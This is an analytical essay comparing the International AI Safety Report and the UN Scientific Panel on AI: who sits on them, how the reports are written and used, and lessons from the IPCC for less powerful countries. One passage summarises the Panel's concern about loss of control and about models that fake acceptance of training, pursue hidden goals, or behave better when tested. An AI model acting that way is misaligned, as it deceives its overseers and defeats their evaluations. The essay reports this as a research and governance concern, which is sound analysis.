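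Western countries make up 15% of UN members but hold 45% of the national seats on the Safety Report's panel and 38% of those on the UN Panel. African countries make up 28% of members but hold 10% and 20% of the seats, respectively. The UN Panel is therefore more representative, but the Western group's share of its seats is still more than twice its share of UN members. By population, Asia and the Pacific are the most underrepresented on the UN Panel, with over half of the world's people and a quarter of the seats.

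The two assessments draw on surprisingly different sets of countries. Twenty countries have someone on each panel. Another 17, including Egypt, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and the United States, appear only on the UN Panel, and nine, including Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and Ukraine, appear only on the Safety Report's panel. Together the assessments cover 46 countries and leave out 147. Like Bengio, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras was involved in both, as India's nominee to the Safety Report and a member of the UN Panel.

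The United States no longer has a nominee to the Safety Report, though the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 still lists one, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. In the table, the American departure removes one seat out of 30, but it may matter far more to a report on frontier AI, since the American government has authority over most of the leading developers.

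### Who does the writing

Sitting on an advisory panel is separate from writing the report. Bengio and colleagues credit 33 writers besides the chair, and give their institutions but not their nationalities. About eleven work at American institutions and about eleven at British ones, with five in the European Union, two in Canada and one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in China. The other three are independent or hard to place. None works at an institution that is clearly in Africa, Latin America, India or Southeast Asia. The senior advisers are a little more mixed, with four of the 24 working at universities in Brazil, Chile or China. The secretariat has nine people at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

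Counting by nationality might give a different picture, because many AI researchers work abroad. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers migrate. A Ghanaian professor who has spent twenty years in Boston would count as African by nationality and American by workplace. She might know both places well, or know little about what the ministry in Accra now needs. IISD's list of UN Panel members gives their countries but names an employer for only a few. Livingstone, at the London School of Economics, and Ravindran both work in the country listed for them, but two members are too few to show whether the same is true of all 40.

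Working time is probably divided even more unevenly than seats. If each of the 29 national nominees spent five days a year on the Safety Report and each of the 33 writers spent 30 (both day counts are invented), the nominees would supply 145 of 1,135 days, or about 13%, and the three from Africa about 1%. These totals exclude the secretariat, whose staff may work on the report for much of the year.

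The nominees also have very different jobs, so some have more help than others. More than half of those on the 2025 list were government officials or advisers, while Brazil, Chile, China and India nominated professors and Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer. An official in a large science ministry can ask colleagues to read a draft chapter on cyberattacks, but a deputy director in a small ICT ministry may have to read the whole draft alone, between other tasks.

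A count of seats also excludes outside reviewers. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, along with Digital Umuganda from Rwanda and Qhala from Kenya. None of the well-known Chinese developers was among them, even though China nominated a panel member.

The same pattern appears outside the West. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* is an expert report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) for the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing. Its contributors include people from Brazil, Britain, Germany, Russia and Sri Lanka, but every organisation in the writing group is Chinese. In both projects, people close to the sponsors wrote the report with advice from the wider world. There are ordinary reasons for this, such as time zones, language and who already has a salary, but it means the people choosing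 which studies to cite come from few places.

### Safety institutes and the standards committee

The founders of the network of AI safety institutes were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, list eleven members and count two of them, Kenya and Singapore, as part of the Global South. Their description of the network needs some caution because they also wrongly treat the International AI Safety Report as its publication. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, which leaves Kenya as the only developing country in the group.

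Much of the imbalance arises because membership requires an institute, or at least an office that can act as one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average institute's budget at $10 million and its staff at a few dozen. That is negligible for the American or British government, but a small country might have to take the same money and people from its regulator or cyber-defence team.

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee that writes AI standards, has more than 60 national members. Somewhat over half are participating members, which are required to vote. The others are observers, which receive drafts and can comment on them but don't vote. A national standards body can usually choose either status, so being an observer often reflects a lack of staff and money more than exclusion by other countries.

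Even a voting member may take part in very little of the drafting. The UN advisory body counted three AI-related standards from the main international bodies in 2018 and 117 by mid-2024. Experts in working groups, many of them company employees, draft these texts over months or years. A country with two volunteers can help write only one or two of them, although it can vote on every draft.

Certification of companies is even more concentrated. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the Global North has almost all the recognised accreditation bodies for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and most of the certifiers they approve and the companies certified so far. If a developing country votes for a standard, its companies may therefore have to pay a foreign firm to certify that they meet it.

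### Speeches about AI at the United Nations

Two counts show a steep rise in the number of speakers who raise AI at the UN General Assembly. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said as he closed the 2026 annual debate that 128 delegations had raised AI in the hall, up from five four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, says in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017.

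The numbers differ because Rahman counted delegations that spoke in one debate, while Gill counted leaders over a whole week, which also includes other meetings. Gill's comparison starts in Guterres's first year in office, and Rahman's starts in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Both therefore run from a time when few politicians thought about AI to one when nearly all did, and the rise would look much the same for speeches in most national parliaments.

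A count of the delegations that mentioned AI doesn't show how many want to govern it. President Trump told the Assembly in New York that the people who had exaggerated global warming were now exaggerating AI, and his speech counts the same as one asking for a binding treaty.

These counts measure only the first of the five levels of influence, being present, and are at best weak evidence of the second. Simply comparing countries with and without seats wouldn't reveal the higher levels either. Governments that already care about AI are more likely to seek a seat, and a report might reflect their views because those views were common among experts anyway. Absence is also hard to interpret. Barbados might be missing from a committee because it can't afford to send anyone, and the United States because it doesn't think it needs to.

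Counting seats in international initiatives also leaves out what countries do at home. Okolo and Raji name 13 African countries that had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and the African Union has a strategy for the whole continent. Few of the 13 had been party to any of the initiatives in the UN's 2024 sample.

### What governments ask for

The best record of what participants want comes from the consultation before the Geneva meeting. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies, civil society and academics, put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

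The form asked respondents, including the OECD (2026), for their priorities for urgent action. Each could choose up to four of seven themes, so nobody had to choose between safety and capacity-building. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, chose both, along with the social and economic implications of AI and the interoperability of different countries' rules. The responses therefore can't show that governments care about development and everyone else cares about safety.

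"First" presumably means that a theme got the most ticks. If 90% of governments ticked capacity-building, ITU's summary would read the same whether 85% or 20% ticked safety. The summary also omits how many governments replied and where they were, so the result could come from poor countries, rich ones or both. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and organisations that think the UN is a waste of time were unlikely to fill in the form. This makes the 500 requests for another meeting weaker evidence of demand.

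Capacity-building and safety overlap. According to World Bank figures that Gill cites, high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government that asks for help setting up such a team, or a laboratory to test chatbots in local languages, is asking for the capacity to do safety work. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue says that countries need capacity and "not access alone". The co-chairs used "capacity" to mean the skills, computing power and institutions to develop and govern AI.

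Some governments directly ask for power over the rules. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries shouldn't merely receive standards they had little part in shaping. Belize's prime minister warned of dependence on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". At the November summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said her government should be able to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. She also agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. The cut-off demand is a market-access condition, which Barbados has too small a market to impose alone.

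Lack of money is the obvious obstacle to building the capacity governments want. Guterres has proposed a global fund with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the closing declaration in Barbados named no donors, according to the Berliner Zeitung. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the usual diagnosis is wrong, because training people achieves little unless somebody pays them to check AI systems. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems across most of the Global South in ten years, while researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. They want development banks and charities to require an independent evaluation of the AI they fund. Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, carries out such evaluations, so it would gain from the rule. The argument still seems plausible, because a trained auditor who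 has no clients in Nairobi will probably move to London.

### Country rankings and public opinion

The Global Index for AI Safety, which Zeng Yi's group in Beijing published in 2025, scores countries on how prepared they are to deal with AI risks. It doesn't survey what governments or citizens want. Researchers chose the indicators, which include participation in international AI governance. Taking part therefore raises a country's score by itself, so a high score isn't evidence that taking part makes a country better prepared.

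Opinion polls are a closer measure of whose rules people would accept. In the first months of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government and 53% trusted the EU, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Trust in one's own government varied widely between countries, at about nine in ten people in India but only about one in five in Greece.

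The two frontier countries came last, and the EU did about as well as people's own governments. That may help a government that wants to copy European rules, since its voters are less likely to object to their origin. But the respondents were judging the EU from a distance, and most had probably never read any of the AI Act. They also answered more than a year before the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5, so trust in the United States may have fallen since.

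## How the two international scientific assessments of AI are written and used

A seat on an advisory panel is of little use if the member can't affect the text or if nobody acts on it. Government nominees to the International AI Safety Report comment on a draft that other people have written, while members of the UN Scientific Panel write their report themselves but don't speak for their countries.

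### The proposal for two assessments

The idea of running two assessments side by side predates the UN Panel. Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues proposed it in August 2024 in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They argued that no single process could meet all the demands on it. Governments take findings more seriously when they have helped to produce them, but involving governments takes years and invites bargaining over the wording, while AI models change within months. Under the paper's proposal, the UN would run a slow, broad assessment with heavy involvement from member states, somewhat like its climate panel. Independent scientists, working at some distance from politics, would write a yearly report on only the risks of advanced AI.

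Two assessments now exist, and they divide the subject roughly as the paper suggested. But the UN Panel also has to report every year, and governments neither negotiate nor approve its text, so both assessments are fast and led by scientists. Nobody is producing the slower assessment the paper proposed, which was meant to make governments feel that the findings were theirs.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

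Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the report after the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government, an interim version followed in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Britain is still more involved in the project than any other country. Its AI Security Institute supplies most of the secretariat, and the Crown owns the report's copyright.

Bengio and colleagues describe how they made the second edition, which came out in February 2026:

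1. Two advisers helped Bengio plan the report between February and July 2025. After a long consultation, the team limited it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.
2. The writers drafted the chapters under chapter leads and two lead writers.
3. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts.
4. The team put the chapters together and sent the whole draft to the government nominees, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.
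5. The writers and Bengio considered the comments and used the ones they thought appropriate. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the result.

The nominees gave "technical feedback only". Suppose Rwanda's nominee thinks the section on AI-assisted crime overlooks fraud on mobile-money platforms. She can tell the writers and send them studies, and they may well add a paragraph. If they don't, she can't insert one herself or hold up publication. But she could ask for the report to note her dissenting view, which the procedures allow.

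The rule restricts powerful governments as much as any other. Neither China's nominee nor an American nominee could have deleted a finding about their own country's models. This may suit a small country better than requiring every government to approve the text, because line-by-line negotiation favours governments that can send the most lawyers and stay the longest.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the nominees made any difference. They would need the drafts and the comments on them to find out whether the Kenyan nominee changed a text (the third level of influence). A country's name on the list also doesn't mean that its government agrees with the report, which carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any of the governments that supported it.

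### How the UN chose its Panel

The UN Panel began as a recommendation of the High-level Advisory Body, according to Minkara. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, which also set up the Global Dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. In UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), India's delegate recalled that member states had adopted the terms by consensus. Under the resolution, the Panel is to publish a yearly summary of existing research that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe any. It may also issue short thematic briefs, but it may not cover military uses of AI.

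More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Secretary-General Guterres drew up the final list, though governments could evidently back a candidate, since Ukraine's delegate described the Russian member as Russia's nominee. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one.

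The General Assembly voted on the list as a whole on 12 February 2026. At the same meeting it appointed two inspectors to another UN body without a vote, and it might have appointed the Panel the same way if the United States hadn't requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states didn't vote, which could mean anything from mild disapproval to absence from the meeting.

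The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone the technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The United States said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel anyway, as did Russia and China.

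Ukraine supported having a panel and objected only to the Russian expert, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank. The UN's summary of the meeting gives no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

The Panel can only review research, not regulate AI, so the American objection is partly misplaced. It makes more sense as a worry that an agreed account of a problem will make it easier for others to propose rules. The Panel has given that worry some support. Its members start from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this scale, and they describe a UN-based platform for talks between governments and developers as "one promising option". The UN created the Panel, so the Panel is not an ideal judge of the UN's suitability for this role.

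The US government broke with the Safety Report more quietly, and the report no longer has an American nominee. American researchers and companies still contribute to it, and two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the UN Panel. Both assessments therefore draw on American expertise without the US government's involvement. China's government is still involved in both. It has a nominee on the Safety Report's panel, and at the vote in February it asked the UN Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

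### How the UN Panel wrote its first report

The members first met in March 2026 and had to publish their report by the start of July. They split into seven working groups, on subjects ranging from the science of AI to child safety, and ranked the groups they wanted to join. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group with at least one volunteer from each working group made the urgent editorial decisions. Bengio told the Assembly that most members had two or three meetings a week. They met in person only once, for three days in Madrid in April, when they decided what the report would cover.

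The Panel's donors, according to the United Nations, are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic fund. Rich countries outside the AI frontier therefore pay for much of the work. UN officials run the secretariat, and three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answer to the Panel on content, to keep the UN from steering the text.

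In Madrid the members also discussed what to do if one member's strong objection to a finding held up the whole report. They agreed that each member would read the finished text and either approve it or have a disagreement stated at the end. No member recorded a disagreement. According to UN Transcripts, Bengio stressed that no member could veto the majority view.

Ressa told the Assembly that agreement across national lines had been "remarkably easy" on most issues, but that forty people who must agree end up near the centre, so governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her warning is useful, but she is a co-chair who has spoken of an "information Armageddon", and other members may have thought the agreed text was too alarming. Because no dissents were recorded, outsiders can't tell how many members found it too alarming or too cautious.

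The United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened. Before the full report in 2027, the Panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety, and whether existing governance instruments work. It may add others on space, quantum technology, the courts, and financial markets.

The preliminary report didn't go through the Safety Report's rounds of outside review. Bengio said that the Panel might set up a way to consult other experts for later reports. This would help, because the short timetable led to some mistakes. In the summary, the Panel's members write that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in a later chapter they give the starting year as 1940 and make clear that the figure is for the United States. They also write that AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code, but their source is a blog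 post by the head of one company, Google. And they repeat the figure of 118 countries outside major AI governance discussions without mentioning that it comes from a narrow sample. None of these mistakes affects a main conclusion, but a careful outside reader would probably have caught all three.

### What the two reports contain

| | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel's preliminary report, July 2026 |
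|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in seven fields, without military uses |
| Loss of control | A section of about eight pages | Short passages in several chapters |
| Inequality between countries | Figures on uneven adoption, but no section of its own | Two of the eight main findings, and much of a third |
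| Languages | No section of its own | Part of a main finding, a map and a page of examples |
| Disagreement | Writers describe disputes among experts, and can note a dissent | Members could have a dissent stated at the end, and none did |

Both assessments discuss loss of control, the possibility that AI systems will operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The UN Panel, which has more members from developing countries, gives this risk less space, but its conclusion is at least as strong. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though the systems were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. In July, the UN Panel wrote that the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act.

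The Panel reasons that current oversight can't reliably catch a model that pretends to accept its training, secretly pursues other goals, or behaves better when it recognises a test. If a model can do these things, a good test result may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use. The Panel doesn't estimate how likely a serious loss of control is. It cites no study in the paragraph where it makes the claim, although it cites research on deception and test recognition elsewhere. A minister who wanted to know how worried to be would need to read the Safety Report's longer treatment.

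The two assessments differ most on inequality. The Safety Report states in its opening pages that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The United Nations panel focuses more on who controls AI systems. It notes that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and that wider access to computing power would make it harder to coerce a country by threatening to cut off its access. The panel also thinks that building advanced AI may now take coalitions of countries that pool data, money and energy. These points bear directly on whether countries outside the frontier can influence AI, and a government could use them in a negotiation.

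The Panel writes that AI developers serve only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, although over 1,000 already have enough speakers, data and digital infrastructure to be included. One of its examples is Tigrinya, which between 7 and 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A patient was told through machine translation that he had received "intravenous insecticides" when the original word was antibiotics, and another translation replaced smallpox with syphilis.

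Both teams are supposed to record disagreement, whether in the research or among their own members. The UN Panel describes disputes in the research fairly well. Its report cites a study that found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, alongside Danish data that show almost no effect. It also lists subjects on which the Panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as whether AI will help terrorists start a pandemic. But the report doesn't show where the Panel's members disagree with each other. It says only that they agree broadly and that none has to endorse every point, so a reader can't tell which points a member from Uganda or Russia would have left out.

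### Whether wider membership explains the difference

The panel with more members from Africa and other developing regions wrote more about inequality and languages. Some of its members probably contributed to this difference. Ressa told the Assembly that members from the "global majority" had a strong voice in the debate and pressed the Panel to look for opportunities. The references also include members' own research. Bilal Mateen, the member from Pakistan, is the first author of a study of an AI system that supports clinicians in Kenya, and Tuka Alhanai, from the United Arab Emirates, led a study on improving models in African languages.

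However, the two teams also had different instructions. The General Assembly asked the UN Panel to cover opportunities, risks and impacts, so any competent group would have had to discuss development. The Safety Report deliberately narrowed its scope in 2026, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel. Its 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy and the environment, and had a section on the divide between countries in AI research and development. The process was much the same in both years, with a small writing team and a panel of government nominees, but the 2026 edition dropped most of those subjects because the team had changed the scope. A difference in scope could therefore also account for much of the difference between the Safety Report and the UN report.

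Nationality is also a poor guide to what a member knows. The Panel took its figures on languages from a study co-written by Anna Korhonen, the member from Finland, who works at the University of Cambridge. A panel with fewer members from developing countries could easily have included her. Having a member who studied the subject seems to have been what mattered. Wider membership makes that more likely for subjects such as clinics in Kenya, but it isn't the only way to find members with the right expertise.

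A better test would compare drafts. If the working groups' first outlines had little about languages and members from Ethiopia or Burkina Faso added more, that would be decent evidence that those members influenced the text. The Panel could help by publishing its drafts, or at least a record of who proposed what, though members might then speak less freely.

The two reports also aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Bengio and India's nominee are involved in both, and two senior advisers to the Safety Report, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, sit on the UN Panel. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report in at least seven places, including its account of the "evidence dilemma", where governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early or act too late if they wait for proof.

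### Who has used the reports

Governments often praise both reports in documents and speeches, but it is much harder to find a government that says it changed a decision because of either one.

Much of the praise comes from sponsors. The Safety Report opens with forewords by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister. Narayan, whose government commissioned the report, calls it an essential tool for policymakers. Vaishnaw, whose government was about to host the next summit, hoped the report would help countries shape their national strategies. He also wrote that safety in the Global South depends on fair access to computing power and data. Four months later, India's delegate asked the UN Panel not to focus solely on risks and to give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit. These positions are consistent, but they suggest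 that India took from the Safety Report what already fitted its priorities.

Singapore is a more substantial case. Its government hosted a conference in April 2025 at which researchers from many countries, including the United States and China, drew up *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They started from the first Safety Report and turned the risks it described into a list of research problems. A country outside the frontier thus used an assessment to help set an agenda, which is the second level of influence. It is unclear whether any laboratory then worked on something it would otherwise have ignored, since many of the problems were already popular.

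In the European Union, the Safety Report's influence is hard to separate from that of the people who worked on it. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the 2026 edition, chaired another. The code deals with many of the same risks as the report. But the European Commission would probably have wanted Bengio and Schaake even if the report had never existed, and they would have brought the same knowledge. The two projects drew on the same community of experts, as Haas's theory of shared expertise would predict, but this doesn't show that the report produced the code.

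The UN Panel's report is only a few months old, so it has had little time to affect a law. Its first official use was at the Global Dialogue. El Salvador, one of the Dialogue's co-chairs, had said in June that the organisers were looking for ways to work the Panel's experience into the thematic discussions. Researchers in a frontier country also noticed the report quickly. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from a Fudan University centre in Shanghai, appeared within a week.

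"We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said at the launch, according to UN News. Once governments share a report, they can't use ignorance as an excuse for doing nothing, and a delegate from a small ministry can cite something that a large delegation can't easily dismiss. Latvia's delegate similarly called the forthcoming report a shared reference point for discussions at the UN. Such a report could matter a good deal to countries without their own experts, but its influence would rarely be visible in a law.

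Governments seem unsure what to do with the findings. In the *EU Statement* (2026), delivered to the Assembly in June, the European Union's 27 members asked the co-chairs how states should use the findings and which misuses would worry the Panel most. They also suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, two of which, the environment and children, are on the Panel's list. The EU and the Panel most likely reached these obvious topics separately, because the co-chairs read out their list at the same meeting and said that the Panel's members had already discussed it.

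The developing countries' requests have been less successful. At the June meeting, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 mostly developing countries. It asked about technology transfer, financing, and intellectual property barriers, none of which is on the list of planned briefs. The Panel may still take them up in 2027, and it put capacity at the centre of its report. But so far, the bloc seems to have had more success in getting the Panel created than in deciding what it studies next.

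To show that a report changed a decision, a researcher would want a government's plan from before publication, a different plan from afterwards, and some sign that officials read the report in between. For example, a health ministry might plan to buy a medical chatbot tested only in English, then read about the insecticides and require tests in local languages. A memo giving that reason for the change would be much stronger evidence than even many speeches that quote the Panel. Such memos rarely become public, so the absence of known cases doesn't prove that there are none.

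### Criticisms and replies

Galdon Clavell and Magaard, in their study of AI auditing in the Global South, criticize the Safety Report for concentrating on frontier risks when many people there already face harm from ordinary algorithms that decide who gets a benefit or a loan. They wrongly attribute the report to the network of AI safety institutes, which was formed a year after governments asked for the report. They may have made this mistake because the British institute belongs to the network and also supplies much of the report's secretariat. The mistake doesn't refute their criticism, but because the network didn't produce the report, the report's scope is weak evidence of what network members such as Kenya want.

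Bengio and colleagues reply, in effect, that other assessments, such as the UN Panel's, cover the broader harms. This reply is weaker if either assessment lacks time or money, or if ministers read only one of them. Frontier risks also matter to poorer countries. The UN Panel found that the Global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI, because its countries rely on foreign software and have less capacity to recover from an attack. If a model helps criminals shut down hospitals, a country with no incident-response team will probably suffer more than Britain.

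India and the Group of 77 have pressed the UN Panel to do more for development. The preliminary report covers this more than they might have expected. It describes AI screening for diabetic eye disease that has reached over 600,000 people in India, a tool in Rwanda that gives health workers clinical support in Kinyarwanda, and early warnings of food crises that helped households in 12 countries. But the report can only draw on existing research about AI's effects, which it says comes mainly from rich, English-speaking countries and from formal jobs. It acknowledges that policies based on this research may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. Adding panel members from Senegal or Uganda doesn't fill this gap unless somebody also funds research there.

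The bloc also asked for concrete recommendations, and Brazil's delegate spoke as though the Panel would make them. Bengio answered that it makes none, because recommendations would quickly politicise it. India had warned against "policy prescription" earlier in the same meeting, so developing countries aren't united on this. Recommendations could help a ministry with three AI specialists, which may not know what to do with a list of risks. On balance, though, Bengio seems right, because if the Panel told governments what to do, each of them would have a reason to fight over its membership, and the countries with the most diplomats would tend to win.

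Independence is a harder problem. Britain asked the members in February to publish their procedures for handling evidence and disagreement, and the EU asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest when some members have ties to technology companies. Ressa replied that members disclose their interests continuously and that the Panel strictly limits access to its meetings and documents. Limiting access protects members from pressure, but it doesn't let readers check the Panel's independence for themselves.

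One passage in the preliminary report shows why readers might want to know about members' interests. It states that an AI health assistant reached 93% accuracy in diagnosis, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. The text doesn't name the assistant, but it cites a trade magazine article about a system from the health business of Sber, Russia's largest bank, which the state controls. Ukraine had abstained in February over a Russian expert's links to a state-owned bank. There is no sign of who proposed the example, and it may have come from someone with no connection to Sber. But a company's product shouldn't appear in a UN assessment with only a trade article as evidence, and a public register of members' interests would at least let readers judge such cases.

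American companies have a similar but much larger presence in the evidence. The Panel's account of how well AI can find software vulnerabilities relies heavily on what Anthropic published about its own Mythos model, which was hard to avoid because few outsiders had access to the model. The Panel's members complain that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Scientists from 37 countries can weigh that evidence and draw their own conclusions, but they can't assess a risk that a developer has found and not disclosed.

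## What earlier scientific assessments did for less powerful countries

Both AI assessments are too new to have much of a record, but scientists have been writing international assessments of the ozone layer and the climate since the 1980s. The results for countries with little power have been mixed. India mostly distrusted the early climate reports. A group of small island states, some of which had no authors on the assessments, got a temperature target into a treaty and then got an assessment written about that target.

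### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

The best-known theory of why some assessments matter comes from a Harvard research programme, which Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson turned into a book in 2006. Its researchers compared assessments of climate, biodiversity, acid rain and other problems. In the opening chapter, *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) explain that the team first expected an assessment's influence to depend on its credibility, meaning whether users believed the science. Halfway through, the team decided that users also had to find an assessment relevant to a decision they faced, and legitimate, meaning that its makers had followed a fair procedure and considered the users' concerns. An assessment seemed to need a minimum level of all three qualities, and even then it could fail.

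Users judge for themselves whether a report meets the three conditions, so users in New Delhi can reject a report that users in Oslo accept. Taking part in an assessment can change each of these judgements. A participant can push for questions that her ministry has to answer, watch how the writers handle the evidence, and tell colleagues at home that somebody listened to their objections. Clark and colleagues also warn that the conditions can conflict. A panel may have to choose between the strongest scientists and people whom sceptical governments trust.

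The book's cases support different explanations. One chapter attributes the different reactions of Polish and Bulgarian officials to the way each assessment was made, from collecting the data to writing the final report. Two others, on acid rain in Eastern Europe and on early climate assessments, give much of the credit to political changes. The editors chose the cases to explore ideas and left the testing to later researchers. The reasoning may also be circular, because officials who ignored a report for other reasons may well tell an interviewer that it was unfair.

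### Why India distrusted the early climate reports

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it published its first report in 1990. Few scientists from developing countries took part. Kandlikar and Sagar (1997), in *Climate Change Science and Policy*, studied Indian views of the IPCC. Many researchers in India saw the process as political and unequal, and worried that putting their names to a global "consensus" would endorse it. Some Indian authors felt they had at least raised their concerns, but others doubted that their contributions affected the result.

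Part of the problem was in Delhi, where a single official in the environment ministry handled everything to do with the IPCC, along with other work from the 1992 Rio summit. The panel's requests for names sometimes never reached Indian experts who could have helped, while the same few people received drafts from several working groups. Lack of money was a larger problem. India's new climate research programme had about $2.5 million for five years, when the United States was spending over $1 billion a year. One of India's leading monsoon modellers, an IPCC lead author, had tried for five years without success to get a $10,000 computer.

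Foreign donors paid for most of India's policy research and preferred studies of how to cut emissions. As a result, hardly anyone studied how India might adapt to a changing climate, although its farmers depend on the monsoon. A review of existing literature can't include studies that nobody funded, and the UN Panel now has the same problem with AI in informal jobs.

India did sometimes change the evidence. An American estimate, based largely on measurements from other countries, had put methane emissions from India's rice fields at nearly 40 million tonnes a year. The Indian government feared that such numbers would be used against it in negotiations, so it paid for measurements in its own fields, which put the figure at about 4 million tonnes. Later international estimates took these measurements into account. On the five levels of influence, this counts as a changed text, and it was due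 more to the field data than to any seat on a panel.

Biermann (1999), in *Big Science, Small Impacts*, also found that global environmental assessments had only a limited effect on Indian policy. He gave three reasons: global environmental problems ranked low on the national agenda, India had little independent research on them, and few Southern experts took part in the assessments. He thought a continuing process like the IPCC, which can learn from complaints, had better prospects than a one-off report.

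More Indian authors would probably have helped, but only to a limited extent. Kandlikar and Sagar report that Indian policymakers who talked about climate change mainly feared that a global agreement would slow economic growth. Even a perfectly fair assessment would not have removed that fear, because cutting emissions was expensive in 1997.

### Thirty years of counting authors

The IPCC responded by recruiting more widely. Governments and accredited organisations nominate experts, and the Bureau, an elected group of scientists, chooses among them. Under the rules, each author team should have a mix of expertise, experience, gender and geography, with at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more. *Participant Diversity* (Standring, 2022) reports that the panel picked 721 people from 2,858 nominations for the sixth report. Some governments forward every application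 they receive, while others send only people they consider friendly. Organisations such as the World Meteorological Organization can nominate a scientist whose own government won't.

Ayesha Tandon at Carbon Brief, a climate news site, has published the most complete counts of IPCC authors. Tandon (2023), in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, counted the people with formal responsibility for chapters, grouped by the country where they worked, but left out the hundreds of contributing authors who supply a paragraph or a figure. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, added the next report's authors.

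| IPCC report | Authors | Countries | Working in the Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | about 100 | about 20 | 11% |
| Sixth, 2021–2023 | over 700 | 87 | 38% |
| Seventh, authors chosen in 2025 | over 660 | 90 | 42% |

Half of the seventh report's authors are citizens of Global South countries. The share is lower in the main count, which lists people like the Kenyan and Chilean scientists under Britain.

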